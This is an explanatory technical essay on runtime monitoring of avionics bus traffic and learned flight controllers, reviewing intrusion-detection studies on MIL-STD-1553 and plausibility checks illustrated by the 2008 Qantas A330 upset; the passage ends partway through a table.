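# Specification-based runtime monitoring of learned controllers, compared with avionics traffic monitors

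## What are scheduled avionics traffic, learned controllers and runtime monitors?

Specification-based runtime monitoring checks a running system against a specification, which is a statement, written before operation, of what the system must or may do. Avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, suit this kind of monitoring well because many aircraft computers exchange messages according to a schedule, a table that the integrators fix before the aircraft flies. A device attached to the wiring can store the table and compare each message with the entry for that moment.

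A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that has been trained to map inputs to commands. It is harder to check than scheduled avionics traffic because no table lists the commands it should issue next. The question is whether a model written from a specification can still check those commands during operation, as a monitor checks aircraft messages.

### Scheduled traffic on aircraft

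The clearest case of scheduled traffic is MIL-STD-1553, a United States military standard for a data bus, the shared cable that connects an aircraft's units. It first appeared in 1973. Stan, Elovici and colleagues list the F-15, the F-16, the Apache helicopter and the F-35 among the aircraft that use it, in *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (2017). The technical rules still in force are those in the Department of Defense's *Aircraft Internal Time Division Command/Response Multiplex Data Bus* (1978). According to a note the supplier Alta added to its copy, the later revision, the department's *Digital Time Division Command/Response Multiplex Data Bus* (2018), improved the text and graphics without functional changes.

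One unit, the bus controller, starts every transmission on the bus. The other working units, up to 31 remote terminals, send data only when it commands them to. To fetch a reading, the controller sends a command word containing the terminal's address, a bit for "transmit" or "receive", a subaddress that usually selects the data, and the number of data words to send. The terminal must begin its reply 4 to 12 microseconds later, sending a status word and then, without a gap, up to 32 data words. Each word takes 20 microseconds at the bus's rate of one megabit per second, so the longest such exchange takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

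The standard also provides for a bus monitor, a terminal that receives traffic but sends none. The 1978 text allows the data it collects to be used only for off-line work, such as flight-test or maintenance recording, or to prepare a backup bus controller to take over. These uses don't include raising an alarm in flight, so a live monitor does more than the standard intended for a bus monitor.

MIL-STD-1553 fixes the format of an exchange, but the designers of each aircraft set the schedule, which is the order and timing of the bus controller's commands. Periodic messages go out at fixed intervals, and Stan and colleagues define the major frame as the period within which every periodic message goes out at least once. If an aircraft sends its attitude every 20 milliseconds, its fuel state every 80 and a temperature every 160, the major frame is 160 milliseconds and contains eight attitude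 messages, two fuel messages and one temperature message. Event-driven messages have no period but have a reserved slot in the frame.

Anyone who has the schedule therefore knows who should send, in what order, when, and how many words. Detection experiments on avionics buses use this regularity. However, the standard prescribes no structure for the contents of a data word. The parity bit at the end of each word can reveal some transmission errors, but not a wrong measurement that arrived intact.

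Newer aircraft often run several programs on one shared computer, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. ARINC 653, the operating-system standard for such computers, places programs in partitions, each with its own memory and its own fixed windows of processor time. The Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* describes one implementation, in which the scheduler repeatedly works through a fixed list and gives each entry its own execution window. The length of the whole cycle is also called a major frame, although here it measures processor time, not messages. *Design of major time frame for ARINC 653 partitioned real-time systems* explains that engineers design this cycle when they integrate the partitions.

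These windows give a monitor less information than a 1553 schedule does. *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel* (Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes, 2026) explains that a second scheduler manages the individual processes inside each partition. A monitor using only the windows can therefore determine when a program may run, but not when within the window an output will appear.

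ARINC 664 Part 7 covers the network between computers and loosens the timing further. It builds on Ethernet, which is fast and cheap but was not designed for time-critical data. When stations on a classic Ethernet cable transmit at the same time, their transmissions collide and they have to wait before trying again. Bursts of traffic can also overflow the buffers. Lee, Rachlin and Scandura (2005) concluded in *Safety and Certification Approaches for Ethernet-Based Aviation Databuses* that standard Ethernet needs additional mechanisms before it can carry flight-critical data.

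The remedy in ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network Part 7 Avionics Full Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX) Network* (2005) is the virtual link, a one-way path from one sending computer to one or more receivers. Each link has a maximum frame size (a frame is one packet of data) and a "bandwidth allocation gap" of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 milliseconds. The sender may put at most one frame on the link per gap. A link with a 64-millisecond gap and frames of 1,518 bytes can therefore carry at most about 24 kilobytes per second. Nelson's *ARINC 664p7 Traffic Shaping Features* explains how the network's switches enforce the limit.

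However, the gap between frames is only a minimum, and senders are not synchronized. A sender with no data sends no frame. A monitor that has only these rules can flag a frame that comes from the wrong source or too soon after the previous one (with an allowance of up to half a millisecond for jitter). It cannot flag missing frames unless the integrator has also specified how often the program behind the link must send.

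### Learned controllers

A digital controller repeatedly reads its inputs and outputs a command, at a fixed rate. In a learned controller, the command also depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the controller scores well on some measure of performance.

Learned controllers can fly quadrotors, which are small aircraft with four rotors. The controller in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes each and four outputs, and it updates 100 times per second. It has 5,572 weights if each node has the usual offset term. Training took 6 million steps, or nearly 17 hours of simulated flight. The controller in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) takes camera images of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a total thrust and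 a set of rotation rates 50 times per second. Conventional software turns these into motor commands, and each command holds for 20 milliseconds until the next replaces it.

Some learned controllers also carry a memory from one update to the next. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good performance, to train 1,000 networks, each on a different simulated quadrotor. They then trained one small network of 2,084 parameters to imitate all of them. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and inferred each one's characteristics from the first moments of flight. Such a network is harder to monitor because the right command for a given sensor reading depends on which aircraft it is flying, and the command it gives depends on its recent inputs.

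In conventional flight software, the code can be read as a statement of what its developers intended. DO-178C, the guidance regulators use when approving airborne software, relies on this. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, for the most critical software, each element of source code must trace back to a requirement, and each requirement must trace forward to code and tests. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect even if it works.

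A reviewer has nothing comparable to trace in a neural network. The program that runs in flight is a short series of multiplications and additions, and it looks the same whether the network flies well or badly. In *A Heuristic Approach*, three controllers share one architecture but were rewarded for different performance in training. The one for inspection flights uses less motor effort and settles faster than the one for acrobatics. That difference lies entirely in the weights, and no single weight represents "settle quickly". Zietsman quotes a report for EASA, the European aviation regulator, that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

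Zietsman also blames non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This applies to language models that pick their words partly at random, but much less to a small flight network with fixed weights, which will normally repeat its output given the same inputs and starting memory. The more general difficulty is that a network can behave repeatably but in ways nobody wrote down. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the same mismatch between data-driven training and document-based approval, and cites a literature review in which runtime monitoring meets only some of the certification objectives.

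### Monitors and the errors they make

*Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems*, a survey for NASA by Goodloe and Pike (2010), defines a monitor as something that observes a system's behaviour and detects whether it is consistent with a specification. A runtime monitor does this while the system is operating, early enough for someone or something to react. Runtime monitoring is useful because testing and mathematical proof have practical limits. A catastrophic failure in flight-critical electronics should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour, and a single unit would need more than 100,000 years to accumulate a billion hours of testing. In 2010, it was also impractical to prove that the code of a full industrial system met that standard.

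Goodloe and Pike require that a monitor not disturb the system's functions or deadlines unless the system has violated its specification. In their simplest design, the monitor listens on the shared bus and transmits only if it detects a catastrophic fault. This design needs little extra hardware, but the monitor can assess a computer's health only from the messages that the computer sends.

Monitors go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is the rejection of acceptable behaviour, and a missed detection is the acceptance of unacceptable behaviour. (These terms are safer than "false positive" and "false negative", which authors use inconsistently: Goodloe and Pike at one point call a mistaken alarm a false negative, the reverse of normal usage.)

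Goodloe and Pike draw the situation as three overlapping sets: the behaviours that the specification allows, the behaviours that the monitor allows, and the behaviours that the system actually exhibits. Call them S, A and E. If the specification is right about what is acceptable, both errors can be read off the picture:

- A false alarm is a behaviour in E and S but outside A.
- A missed detection is a behaviour in E and A but outside S.

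On a 1553 bus, for example, the specification allows a terminal 4 to 12 microseconds to reply. A monitor with a 10-microsecond limit would raise a false alarm over a reply at 11. The standard also requires terminals to wait at least 14 microseconds before concluding that no reply is coming. A monitor that tested only for this time-out would fail to flag a reply at 13 as late.

A and S therefore only have to agree on the behaviours in E, so a crude monitor may do very well on a system whose behaviour its designers know. Designers know E much less well for a learned controller, because training produced those behaviours and testing only samples them. In flight, the controller may behave in a way that never appeared in testing and on which A and S disagree.

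The picture also assumes that the specification is correct. If S includes something dangerous, the monitor can match S perfectly and still let the danger through. By the definition above that is a missed detection, but whoever wrote the specification made the error, and improving the monitor won't fix it.

### Why deadlines matter

Some requirements cannot be checked at runtime as written. A safety property states that nothing bad happens, for example that two terminals never transmit at once. A violation occurs at a definite moment, so a monitor that observes it can report it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that the drone reaches its landing pad. However long the monitor waits, the drone may still arrive later, so no finite record proves a violation.

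A deadline removes the problem. "The drone lands within 60 seconds" fails at a definite moment, the sixtieth second, and so becomes a statement that something bad (a missed deadline) does not happen. Goodloe and Pike credit the computer scientist John Rushby with the observation that in real-time systems all properties are in effect safety properties for this reason. The 1553 reply rule already has the required form. If *c* is the time at which a command ends and *s* the time at which the reply begins, both in microseconds, the rule is

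*c* + 4 ≤ *s* ≤ *c* + 12.

A reply that comes too early violates the left-hand side when it arrives. If no reply comes, the right-hand side is violated as soon as 12 microseconds have passed, and the monitor can detect this without observing an event.

The monitor still has two limits. It detects a failure only when the deadline expires, a delay of microseconds on a bus and a full minute in the landing example. Also, when the monitor and the monitored units keep separate clocks, those clocks agree only to within a small margin. Goodloe and Pike show that if events fall within that margin of a deadline, a monitor will produce both kinds of error even when every component is healthy.

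### Dividing the question

The easiest thing to specify about a learned controller is when its outputs appear. A controller that updates 50 times per second must issue a command every 20 milliseconds. A timing check, which tests for the right sender, order and time, can treat that command much like a message on a bus, but it will also accept a disastrous command that arrives on time.

A content check tests whether an output's value is plausible. A sensor reading corresponds to a true value in the world, which other instruments may also measure. A command has no such value to match, because several different thrusts may be equally good at a given moment. A content check can therefore rule out impossible commands but cannot pick the right one.

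The effect of a controller's command depends on the state of the aircraft. A steep roll may be harmless at altitude but fatal just above the ground. To check whether a command is safe, a monitor needs a model of how the aircraft moves. It also needs a fallback for unsafe commands, typically a simpler backup controller that can take over. A monitor that only compares 1553 traffic with its schedule needs neither the model nor the fallback.

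## How does an avionics monitor predict scheduled traffic, and how well does it detect departures?

To check scheduled traffic, a monitor needs a prediction of the next message. Engineers can compute that prediction from the tables the integrators wrote, or a program can learn it from a recording of normal traffic. Only the computed kind is strictly an expected-behaviour model, which is a model derived from a specification that the monitor compares with what the system does. However, most published detection results come from monitors that learned their predictions.

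### Computing the prediction from the configuration

*Embedded real-time monitoring using SystemC in IMA network* (Aloui, Ahamada and colleagues, 2016) proposed a monitor that computes its prediction. The project, a collaboration between the avionics company Thales and the Paris university UPMC, targeted integrated modular avionics connected by an ARINC 664 network. The network's own checks can establish that data arrived intact, but not that a program was supposed to send it, that no expected message is missing, or that the value makes sense.

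The proposed monitor works as follows:

1. Engineers choose particular programs or suspicious behaviours to watch, because simulating all of the aircraft's traffic would take too long.
2. For each chosen program, they write a simplified model of when it communicates. The model leaves out most of what the program computes.
3. They give the model the configuration values that the integrators have already fixed, such as the ARINC 653 major frame and the bandwidth allocation gap of each virtual link.
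4. A simulator runs the model during flight, inside one of the network's switches. The switch is a convenient place because its processor only manages message traffic and has time to spare.
5. The simulator compares the real traffic with the simulated traffic.

The comparison includes a timing check, which the paper calls "temporal consistency". In its case study, three partitions on one computer produce the aircraft's GPS position, speed and angle, and each partition has its own virtual link. The partitions run in a fixed order in every major frame, so their messages should reach the switch in a matching order. With a model of the program, the monitor can also detect that a due message has not arrived, which it could not do from the network rules alone.

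The simulator also runs a content check, called "data consistency", on several consecutive values from the same program. In the case study, it tests whether the change from each value to the next obeys a physical law of variation. For example, an aircraft's speed cannot double between two messages.

Much of the paper concerns the simulator, which has to be as predictable as the software it monitors. SystemC is a library for modelling hardware and software together. Its standard simulator chooses the next process and requests memory during the run. Avionics rules do not allow these memory requests, and the changing order of processes makes the execution time hard to guarantee. Aloui and colleagues therefore used SystemCASS, a simulator that works out a fixed order of execution once, at the start. SystemCASS requires engineers to describe every component as a state machine and to drive all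 of them from one clock. Aloui and colleagues also replaced the remaining memory requests with fixed allocations.

The paper shows how engineers could derive a monitor from configuration tables, but it reports no detection rates, false-alarm rates or measurements of whether the simulation can keep up with the traffic. The demonstrator was still being built when the paper was written, with one circuit board planned to run the three programs and another to act as the switch. The paper also gives no tolerance for the timing check, although a program may send at different points within its window.

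### Learning the prediction from recorded traffic

Stan and colleagues tested their monitor, which watches a MIL-STD-1553 bus. It learns what normal traffic looks like from a few seconds of attack-free operation, not from a specification, so the same software can adapt to any 1553 system without anyone supplying the schedule.

The monitor uses Markov chains, models in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Each state is a kind of message, defined by seven features: the source and destination terminals, the subaddress at each end, the channel, the number of data words, and whether the message is a special "mode" command. Periodic messages have an eighth feature, the time since the same message last appeared.

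To find a message's normal intervals, the program lists the gaps between successive appearances of the message and sorts them by length. It then groups neighbouring gaps that differ by no more than 40 microseconds, the deviation that existing 1553 platforms accept. The average of each group becomes a normal interval. If a message is very rare or has more than three normal intervals, the program classes it as aperiodic, or event-driven, and assigns it to a separate Markov model that ignores time.

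Each model then scores pairs of successive messages. If message *b* follows message *a*, the score is

score(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*) × P(*b* | *a*),

where P(*a*) is the share of the training messages that were *a*, and P(*b* | *a*) is the share of those after which *b* came next. The lowest score of any pair in the training data becomes the threshold, and a lower score in operation raises an alarm. After an alarm, the program also tests the next message against the last one it accepted, so that one injected message does not incriminate the genuine message behind it.

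With this threshold, the model is in effect a list of permitted pairs taken from the training recording. Any pair in the recording passes, however rare it was, and all other pairs score zero.

In terms of Goodloe and Pike's three sets, the monitor builds A, the behaviours it allows, from a sample of E, the behaviours the system exhibits. It does not use S, the behaviours the specification allows. The monitor will therefore accept a fault as normal if the terminal was already misbehaving during the recording, and it will raise a false alarm when a legitimate message missing from the recording first appears.

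### One frame, message by message

The larger of the two test systems has a major frame of 80 milliseconds. Twenty messages go out every 20 milliseconds and one goes out every 80, so a frame contains 4 × 20 + 1 = 81 messages. Suppose the frequent messages, P1 to P20, always go out in that order, and the rare one, Q, follows P20 in one of every four 20-millisecond cycles.

The pair P8–P9 then scores 4/81 × 1, or about 0.049. The pair P20–Q scores 4/81 × 1/4 = 1/81, or about 0.012. No scheduled pair scores lower, so 1/81 is the threshold. Four departures from the schedule have different results:

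- **An unknown message.** An attacker sends a new command, X, in the idle time between P8 and P9. The pair P8–X never occurred in training, so it scores zero and raises an alarm.
- **A copy at the wrong time.** The attacker sends a copy of P9 two milliseconds before the real one is due. The order is right, but only 18 milliseconds have passed since the last P9. The error is 2,000 microseconds, far more than the tolerance of 40, and the monitor raises an alarm.
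- **A forgery at the right time.** P9 carries the altitude, and a compromised terminal sends a false altitude when the bus controller asks for it. The addresses, the word count, the order and the interval are all normal. The pair scores 0.049, exactly as an honest message would, and there is no alarm.
- **A missing message.** Q stops. P1 now follows P20 in every cycle, which is a permitted pair because it already happened in three cycles out of four. If Q comes back later, its interval will be wrong. If it never comes back, the model has nothing to score. A monitor that held the schedule could flag the empty slot within one frame.

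Stan and colleagues expect their monitor to miss most attacks that change only data or status words, or that imitate another unit on schedule, because it extracts no features from those words and cannot identify which device physically sent a message. It can also miss ordinary faults, such as a broken sensor that sends wrong values on time. Such values have contributed to accidents.

### How much the perfect scores prove

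The tests used real 1553 hardware connected to three PCs, which simulated the aircraft's units. In one attack, a compromised terminal used idle time on the bus to overwrite genuine data with false data. In another, it waited for the user to start a special operation and then impersonated the bus controller, broadcasting false data to make the operation fail. In the third, it disrupted the same operation by flooding the bus with commands to random addresses.

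The monitor flagged all 3,432 attack messages and none of the 18,919 normal ones. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of attack messages it flagged) were therefore both 100%. However, all three attacks added messages to the bus, which is the kind of change the monitor can detect. None put a false value into a scheduled message.

The absence of false alarms also comes from very little traffic. The larger system sends 81 messages every 80 milliseconds, or about 1,012 per second, and its test contained 9,675 normal messages, just under 10 seconds of operation. If the messages are independent and each has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^9,675. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/9,675, or 0.00031, which corresponds to one false alarm about every three seconds. The test cannot rule out that rate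 at 95% confidence.

The other two tests help a little. The smaller system sends five messages every 20 milliseconds, so its normal messages add about 37 seconds of traffic. Pooling all three tests lowers the upper limit on the false alarm rate to about one every 16 seconds. Ruling out a rate above one per hour would take about three hours of traffic without an alarm.

Messages on a repeating schedule are not really independent, though. This bus repeats the same frame about 120 times in ten seconds, and a monitor that accepts one frame will probably accept the next. The true false-alarm rate may therefore be far below the limit while the system keeps doing the same thing. But because of this repetition, the test provides almost no evidence about false alarms during a change of flight mode, a restart or a terminal failure, when legitimate traffic is most likely to look strange.

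Stan and colleagues also used two recordings from a real system, whose identity is confidential. One lasted 68.1 seconds and contained 30,034 messages, and the other lasted 83 seconds and contained 47,526. Neither contained an attack, so the tests could measure only false alarms. On the shorter recording, false alarms stopped once the monitor had trained on about three seconds of traffic. On the longer one, they fell close to zero after about five seconds of training and dropped further about 17 seconds later. The journal version, *Intrusion Detection System for the MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (Stan, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), gives about 22 seconds as the training time needed for zero false alarms on a real system. These results are more persuasive than the laboratory ones because the traffic is real, but they cover only a minute or so after training.

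Stan's method did less well when Qiao, He and colleagues rebuilt it in 2020 for *Hybrid Intrusion Detection Mechanisms for Integrated Electronic Systems* and ran it on 153,865 messages from their own simulated system. It detected 81.6% of the attack messages, and 14.0% of its alarms were false. Based on the paper's totals, that is roughly 5,300 false alarms, on 4.6% of the normal messages. The group's own competing method detected 95.0% of the attack messages, and 1.3% of its alarms were false.

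Researchers who rebuild a competitor's method have little incentive to tune it well, so the 81.6% may be too low. Even so, the result shows that the perfect scores do not necessarily carry over to another bus. The winning method also raised about 500 false alarms. If the six periodic commands listed in the paper were the only ones, the normal traffic lasted a little over half an hour, which means one false alarm about every four seconds.

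Later monitors replaced the Markov chains with neural networks. In *AnoMili*, Levy, Maman and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress and reconstruct sequences of four messages, and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. The network scored perfectly on Stan's data and on two new testbeds. When trained on one testbed and run on the other, it still detected every attack, with a precision between 0.98 and 1.00. The researchers conclude that the method can move to another 1553 system without retraining. But the two testbeds differed only in hardware and used the same system specification, so the experiment didn't test the method on a different schedule.

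AnoMili detected the first attack, in which a compromised navigation unit sent a false location to the cockpit display. The number of data words contributed most to the alarm. The network has no access to the location itself, so a false location would have looked normal in a message of the usual length sent when one was due.

In *Anomaly Detection for the MIL-STD-1553B Multiplex Data Bus Using an LSTM Autoencoder* (2024), Harlow, Lachine and Roberge used a similar network and focused more on when an attack begins. An earlier statistical monitor, MAIDENS, compares the distribution of timing features with a normal baseline. It detected every attack in its tests, but could locate the start or end of an attack only to within 10 ± 8 seconds, or about 10,000 messages. The neural network also detected all 15 attacks without a false alarm, and in the first type of attack it located the start to within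 about 6 milliseconds. This precision leaves an investigator far fewer messages to read. It also matters for a monitor that has to intervene in flight, because an uncertainty of ten seconds could make the alarm useless.

Harlow and colleagues counted events rather than individual messages in that study. They grouped suspicious messages into one event until 30 seconds passed without another suspicious message. "No false alarms" therefore means that no separate false event appeared, which is a weaker claim than saying no message was wrongly flagged.

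Their data had another limit, which became clear when Soucy and Lachine reused it in *Feature Engineering for a MIL-STD-1553B LSTM Autoencoder Anomaly Detector*. Each recording contained just over a million messages, but every recording represented an aircraft in cruise. The three recordings of normal flight followed the same schedule and were identical, so the researchers kept only one. Better data is hard to find. For ARINC 429, another avionics bus, *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024) describes the lack of representative recordings as a major barrier, because anyone who wants to build a good detector must first build a test bed or collect data on an aircraft.

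### Messages that wait for an event

Even on a 1553 bus, the schedule does not fully determine the traffic. The bus controller uses an aperiodic message's reserved slot only if some condition holds, so a full slot and an empty slot are both normal. The monitor can predict when the message may appear, but not whether it will.

Such messages are a small part of the traffic, about 3% of the normal messages in Qiao and colleagues' test data. But they can matter a great deal because they often carry commands, while the periodic messages mostly carry routine readings.

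Stan drops the timing feature for these messages and checks only their order. This avoids false alarms over irregular timing, but an attacker who sends a familiar aperiodic command after a familiar predecessor no longer has to get the timing right.

Qiao and colleagues predict the command from the state of the system instead. In their example, the bus controller asks for a temperature every 100 milliseconds and may then switch a heater on or off. From past traffic, a program learned a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions:

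- Above −17.5 °C, no command should follow.
- At or below −17.5 °C but above −19.5 °C, an "off" command should follow if the heater is on.
- At or below −19.5 °C, an "on" command should follow if the heater is off.

An "on" command at −10 °C therefore raises an alarm even if it arrives in a permitted slot. An engineer can also read the tree and compare it with the intended design, which is harder with a neural network. The tree in the paper is based on only eleven examples, so there is little reason to trust its exact thresholds.

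The method has two gaps. First, an attacker can replay an old command when the system is in a state that would justify it. Replay attacks were the hardest for the monitor to detect, and it missed 7.9% of them. Second, and more basic, commands from a ground station depend on a person's decision, so they have no predictable timing or order. The monitor treats all of them as abnormal and refers them to the ground station for confirmation, so every legitimate one causes a false alarm.

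A monitor can predict a periodic reading from a timetable, but to predict an event-driven command it needs a model of the sender's decision rule. For a heater with two thresholds, that rule fits in a few lines.

### Checking who sent the message

A monitor can also look for broken protocol rules without learning what normal traffic looks like. Rogers and Rasmussen (2023), in *Targeted Detection for Attacks on the MIL-STD-1553 Bus*, argue that earlier researchers borrowed techniques from car networks, which made their monitors needlessly complex, inaccurate and inefficient. The 1553 protocol is stricter than the protocols of those networks because only the bus controller may start an exchange. Their monitor uses the protocol to detect a device impersonating the bus controller, with a reported accuracy of 100%. It uses the error flags defined in the standard to detect false replies sent in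 a terminal's name.

This is closer to specification-based monitoring than Stan's method is, because the rules come from the standard and apply to every 1553 system. However, they concern only the sender's identity, so they would not detect a wrong value sent by the genuine terminal.

A monitor can also identify a sender by its electrical signal. Small manufacturing differences give even two transmitters of the same model slightly different voltage patterns. Stan and colleagues' 2020 version added a module that uses these patterns to recognise illegitimate senders, with a precision of at least 0.98 and a recall of at least 0.99. Levy and colleagues found that the method lost accuracy with four or more devices on the bus, so AnoMili has a separate neural network for each device. AnoMili wrongly accepted at most 0.5% of the signals from other devices. But it rejected 2.4% of the genuine signals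 from one device, which would cause more than one false alarm per second if that device sent 50 messages per second.

AnoMili can also detect a device that receives data without transmitting, because any new device adds resistance and capacitance to the bus, which slightly alters the other devices' signals. In the tests, a check run at aircraft startup found the extra device every time, whether or not it transmitted.

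The most recent of these results is from Babir's (2025) master's thesis, *Use of Hardware Fingerprinting for Intrusion Detection in Avionics Systems*. The thesis accepts that monitors based on traffic patterns cannot detect an adversary who mimics normal behaviour, and tests voltage patterns as a substitute for the authentication that 1553 lacks. Supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, identified unauthorised devices perfectly, but unsupervised methods, which look for anything unusual, had limited success. This is a serious weakness because defenders will rarely have labelled examples from an intruder's device.

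Babir also found that the patterns stayed consistent over time, whereas Levy and colleagues assume that the patterns drift with the environment and retrain their networks continuously. The disagreement matters because a monitor that keeps learning during flight can learn incorrect patterns.

### Blocking a message instead of reporting it

Most of these monitors raise an alarm and leave the response to someone else. Levy and colleagues also built a version of AnoMili's sender check that blocks messages. An addition to each unit's transceiver stops any outgoing message whose source address is not on the list of addresses that the unit may use. But when a monitor blocks messages, each false alarm removes a genuine message from the bus. *An Evaluation Framework for Intrusion Prevention Systems on Serial Data Bus Networks* therefore scores how well a detector finds a given attack separately from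 how suitable the detector is for blocking it.

A bus guardian can safely block transmissions because its decision is simple. *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Pfeifer and von Henke, 2007) analysed guardians for a network intended for electronic controls in cars and aircraft. The network's designers assign each unit certain time slots in advance. The guardian is a separate device, placed either between a unit and the bus or at the hub of a star-shaped network. It stores the slot times and lets a unit transmit only during its own slot, so a message that a faulty unit sends at the wrong time never reaches the other units.

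If a transmission ends very close to the end of its slot, some receivers may accept it while others reject it as late. To prevent this, the guardian also withdraws a unit's access if the unit does not start transmitting within a set period after its slot opens. The designers make the slot long enough that any transmission that starts in time will also finish in time.

Pfeifer and von Henke used a proof-checking program to prove, among other things, that all healthy units agree on whether a message is correct and accept only messages from the slot's rightful owner. The proof has to assume either that the guardians work or, in a network without them, that even a faulty unit never transmits outside its slot. Even with guardians, the network's designers assume that at most one unit or channel is faulty at a time. The proof is stronger evidence than a test on ten seconds of traffic, because it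 covers every sequence of events that satisfies the assumptions.

The result is also narrower, because the proof defines a "correct" message as one that arrives on time, has a properly encoded signal, passes a check for transmission errors and matches the receivers' view of the network's state. If a unit sends a false altitude in its own slot, the message can meet all four conditions, and the guardian will let it through.

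## How does an avionics monitor judge whether a value is plausible, and when has it failed?

A monitor has to examine the value itself to detect a false altitude that arrives in the right slot. Engineers mostly use four rules: the value must lie within a range, must not change too fast, must agree with other sources of the same quantity, and must be consistent with physically related quantities.

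### Range and rate of change

A range check accepts a value *x* if

*L* ≤ *x* ≤ *U*,

where *L* and *U* are fixed limits. The widest limits come from the interface document, which lists the unit, range and resolution of each value that a device can send. Knowledge of the aircraft can narrow them.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on a 2008 accident, describes a plausibility check on the Airbus A330. The aircraft's flight control computers use the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, to estimate how close the wing is to stalling. If the angle they were using fell outside −10° to +30°, they switched from their normal control mode to one with fewer protections. Under this rule, 50.6° is implausible and 26° is acceptable, and both values played a part in the accident.

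A range check can also fail because of how a device stores the number. One of the A330's recorders could not represent an angle of attack above 45°, so it stored 50.6° as 5.8°, which would have passed a range check.

A rate check compares each value with the one before:

|*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁| ≤ *r* × Δ*t*,

where Δ*t* is the time between the two readings and *r* is the fastest credible rate of change. The A330's adjustable tailplane, for example, moves at no more than about 1° per second. If two position readings one second apart are −3.0° and −3.6°, the change of 0.6° passes. If the later reading is −5.0°, the change of 2° fails because the mechanism cannot move the surface that fast.

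Choosing *r* is harder for a measurement of the air. At 240 metres per second, a vertical gust of 10 metres per second changes the angle of attack by about 2.4° almost at once. Engineers therefore need recordings from healthy sensors to know how large a jump to allow. The "physical variation law" in the simulator that Aloui and colleagues proposed is a check of this kind. It does not detect an error that grows slowly enough.

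Some systems limit a value's rate of change instead of checking it. A rate limiter replaces a sudden jump with the largest permitted step. This weakens a brief spike, but if a wrong value gets through, the limiter also slows the return to the right one.

### Agreement with other sources

Aircraft often measure the same quantity three times. A monitor can then take the median *m* of the three values and reject source *i* if

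|*x*ᵢ − *m*| > *T* for longer than a time *τ*.

Suppose three sensors report an angle of attack of 2.1°, 2.3° and 50.6°, and the threshold *T* is 5°. The median is 2.3°. The third reading is 48.3° from the median, so it fails the check, while the other two pass. The average of all three is 18.3°, so the median also gives the flight computer a better value to use in the meantime.

The threshold comes from data on how far healthy sensors differ from each other in flight. The time *τ* must be long enough to avoid false alarms when turbulence or a sampling delay briefly separates the sensors' readings, but short enough that a faulty sensor does not stay in use for long.

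When several computers calculate the same result from the same data, their answers should match almost exactly, so a majority vote can replace the median. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual arrangement, in which three channels do the same calculation and a voter outvotes any channel that has a fault.

### Agreement with physics

A monitor without a second sensor may still be able to calculate what a reading should be. With the wings level and no vertical wind, an aircraft's pitch angle *θ* (how far the nose points above the horizon) equals its angle of attack *α* plus its flight-path angle *γ* (how steeply it is climbing). The residual, which is the difference between the observed value and the value the model predicts, is therefore

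*e* = *α* − (*θ* − *γ*),

and the monitor raises an alarm if *e* is too far from zero. In level flight *γ* is zero. If the nose is 2.3° above the horizon and the sensor reports an angle of attack of 50.6°, the residual is 48.3°. For the reading to be right, the aircraft would have to be descending at 48.3°, which at 240 metres per second means losing about 180 metres of altitude every second. The altimeter can settle that immediately.

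This rule comes from geometry, and its tolerance comes from sensor errors and wind. It works without a duplicate sensor, but only if the other readings are right. If they all come from one faulty box, they may all be wrong at once.

The schedule supplies none of these rules. It lists the sender, length and time of the angle-of-attack message, which give a rate check Δ*t* but not *r*. Engineers could fit a sensor with a different range, or move it to the other side of the fuselage, without changing the schedule. The content checks would then be wrong, though the timing check would still work.

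### How two spikes got past the A330's checks

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down, then did so again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, boxes that measure its motion and the air around it. One of them began sending brief false values, or spikes. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The unit flagged most of its inertial data as invalid but sent the spikes in its air data as valid.

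Every 40 milliseconds, the flight control computers compared the three angles of attack with their median. If one differed from the median by more than the threshold for over a second, the computers rejected air data from the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. This is a median check with *τ* = 1 second, so about 25 comparisons in a row had to fail.

For most quantities, the computers also used the median to calculate their commands. The angle of attack was an exception because of where its sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two on the right can be wrong by a similar amount. If the true angle were 3.0° and the sensors read 2.5°, 5.0° and 5.1°, the median would be 5.0°, even though the left sensor was the most accurate. The designers therefore used the average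 of sensors 1 and 2, which is 3.75° in this example.

An average lets a spike through, so the designers added two protections. A rate limiter slowed sudden changes, and if sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, the computer ignored both sensors and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. It then took the current average for one sample, with no rate limit and no comparison with the median, before returning to normal.

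Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator. The sequence was as follows:

| Time since first spike began | Angle sent for sensor 1 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | 50.6° for less than a second, then normal | 2.3° (stored) |
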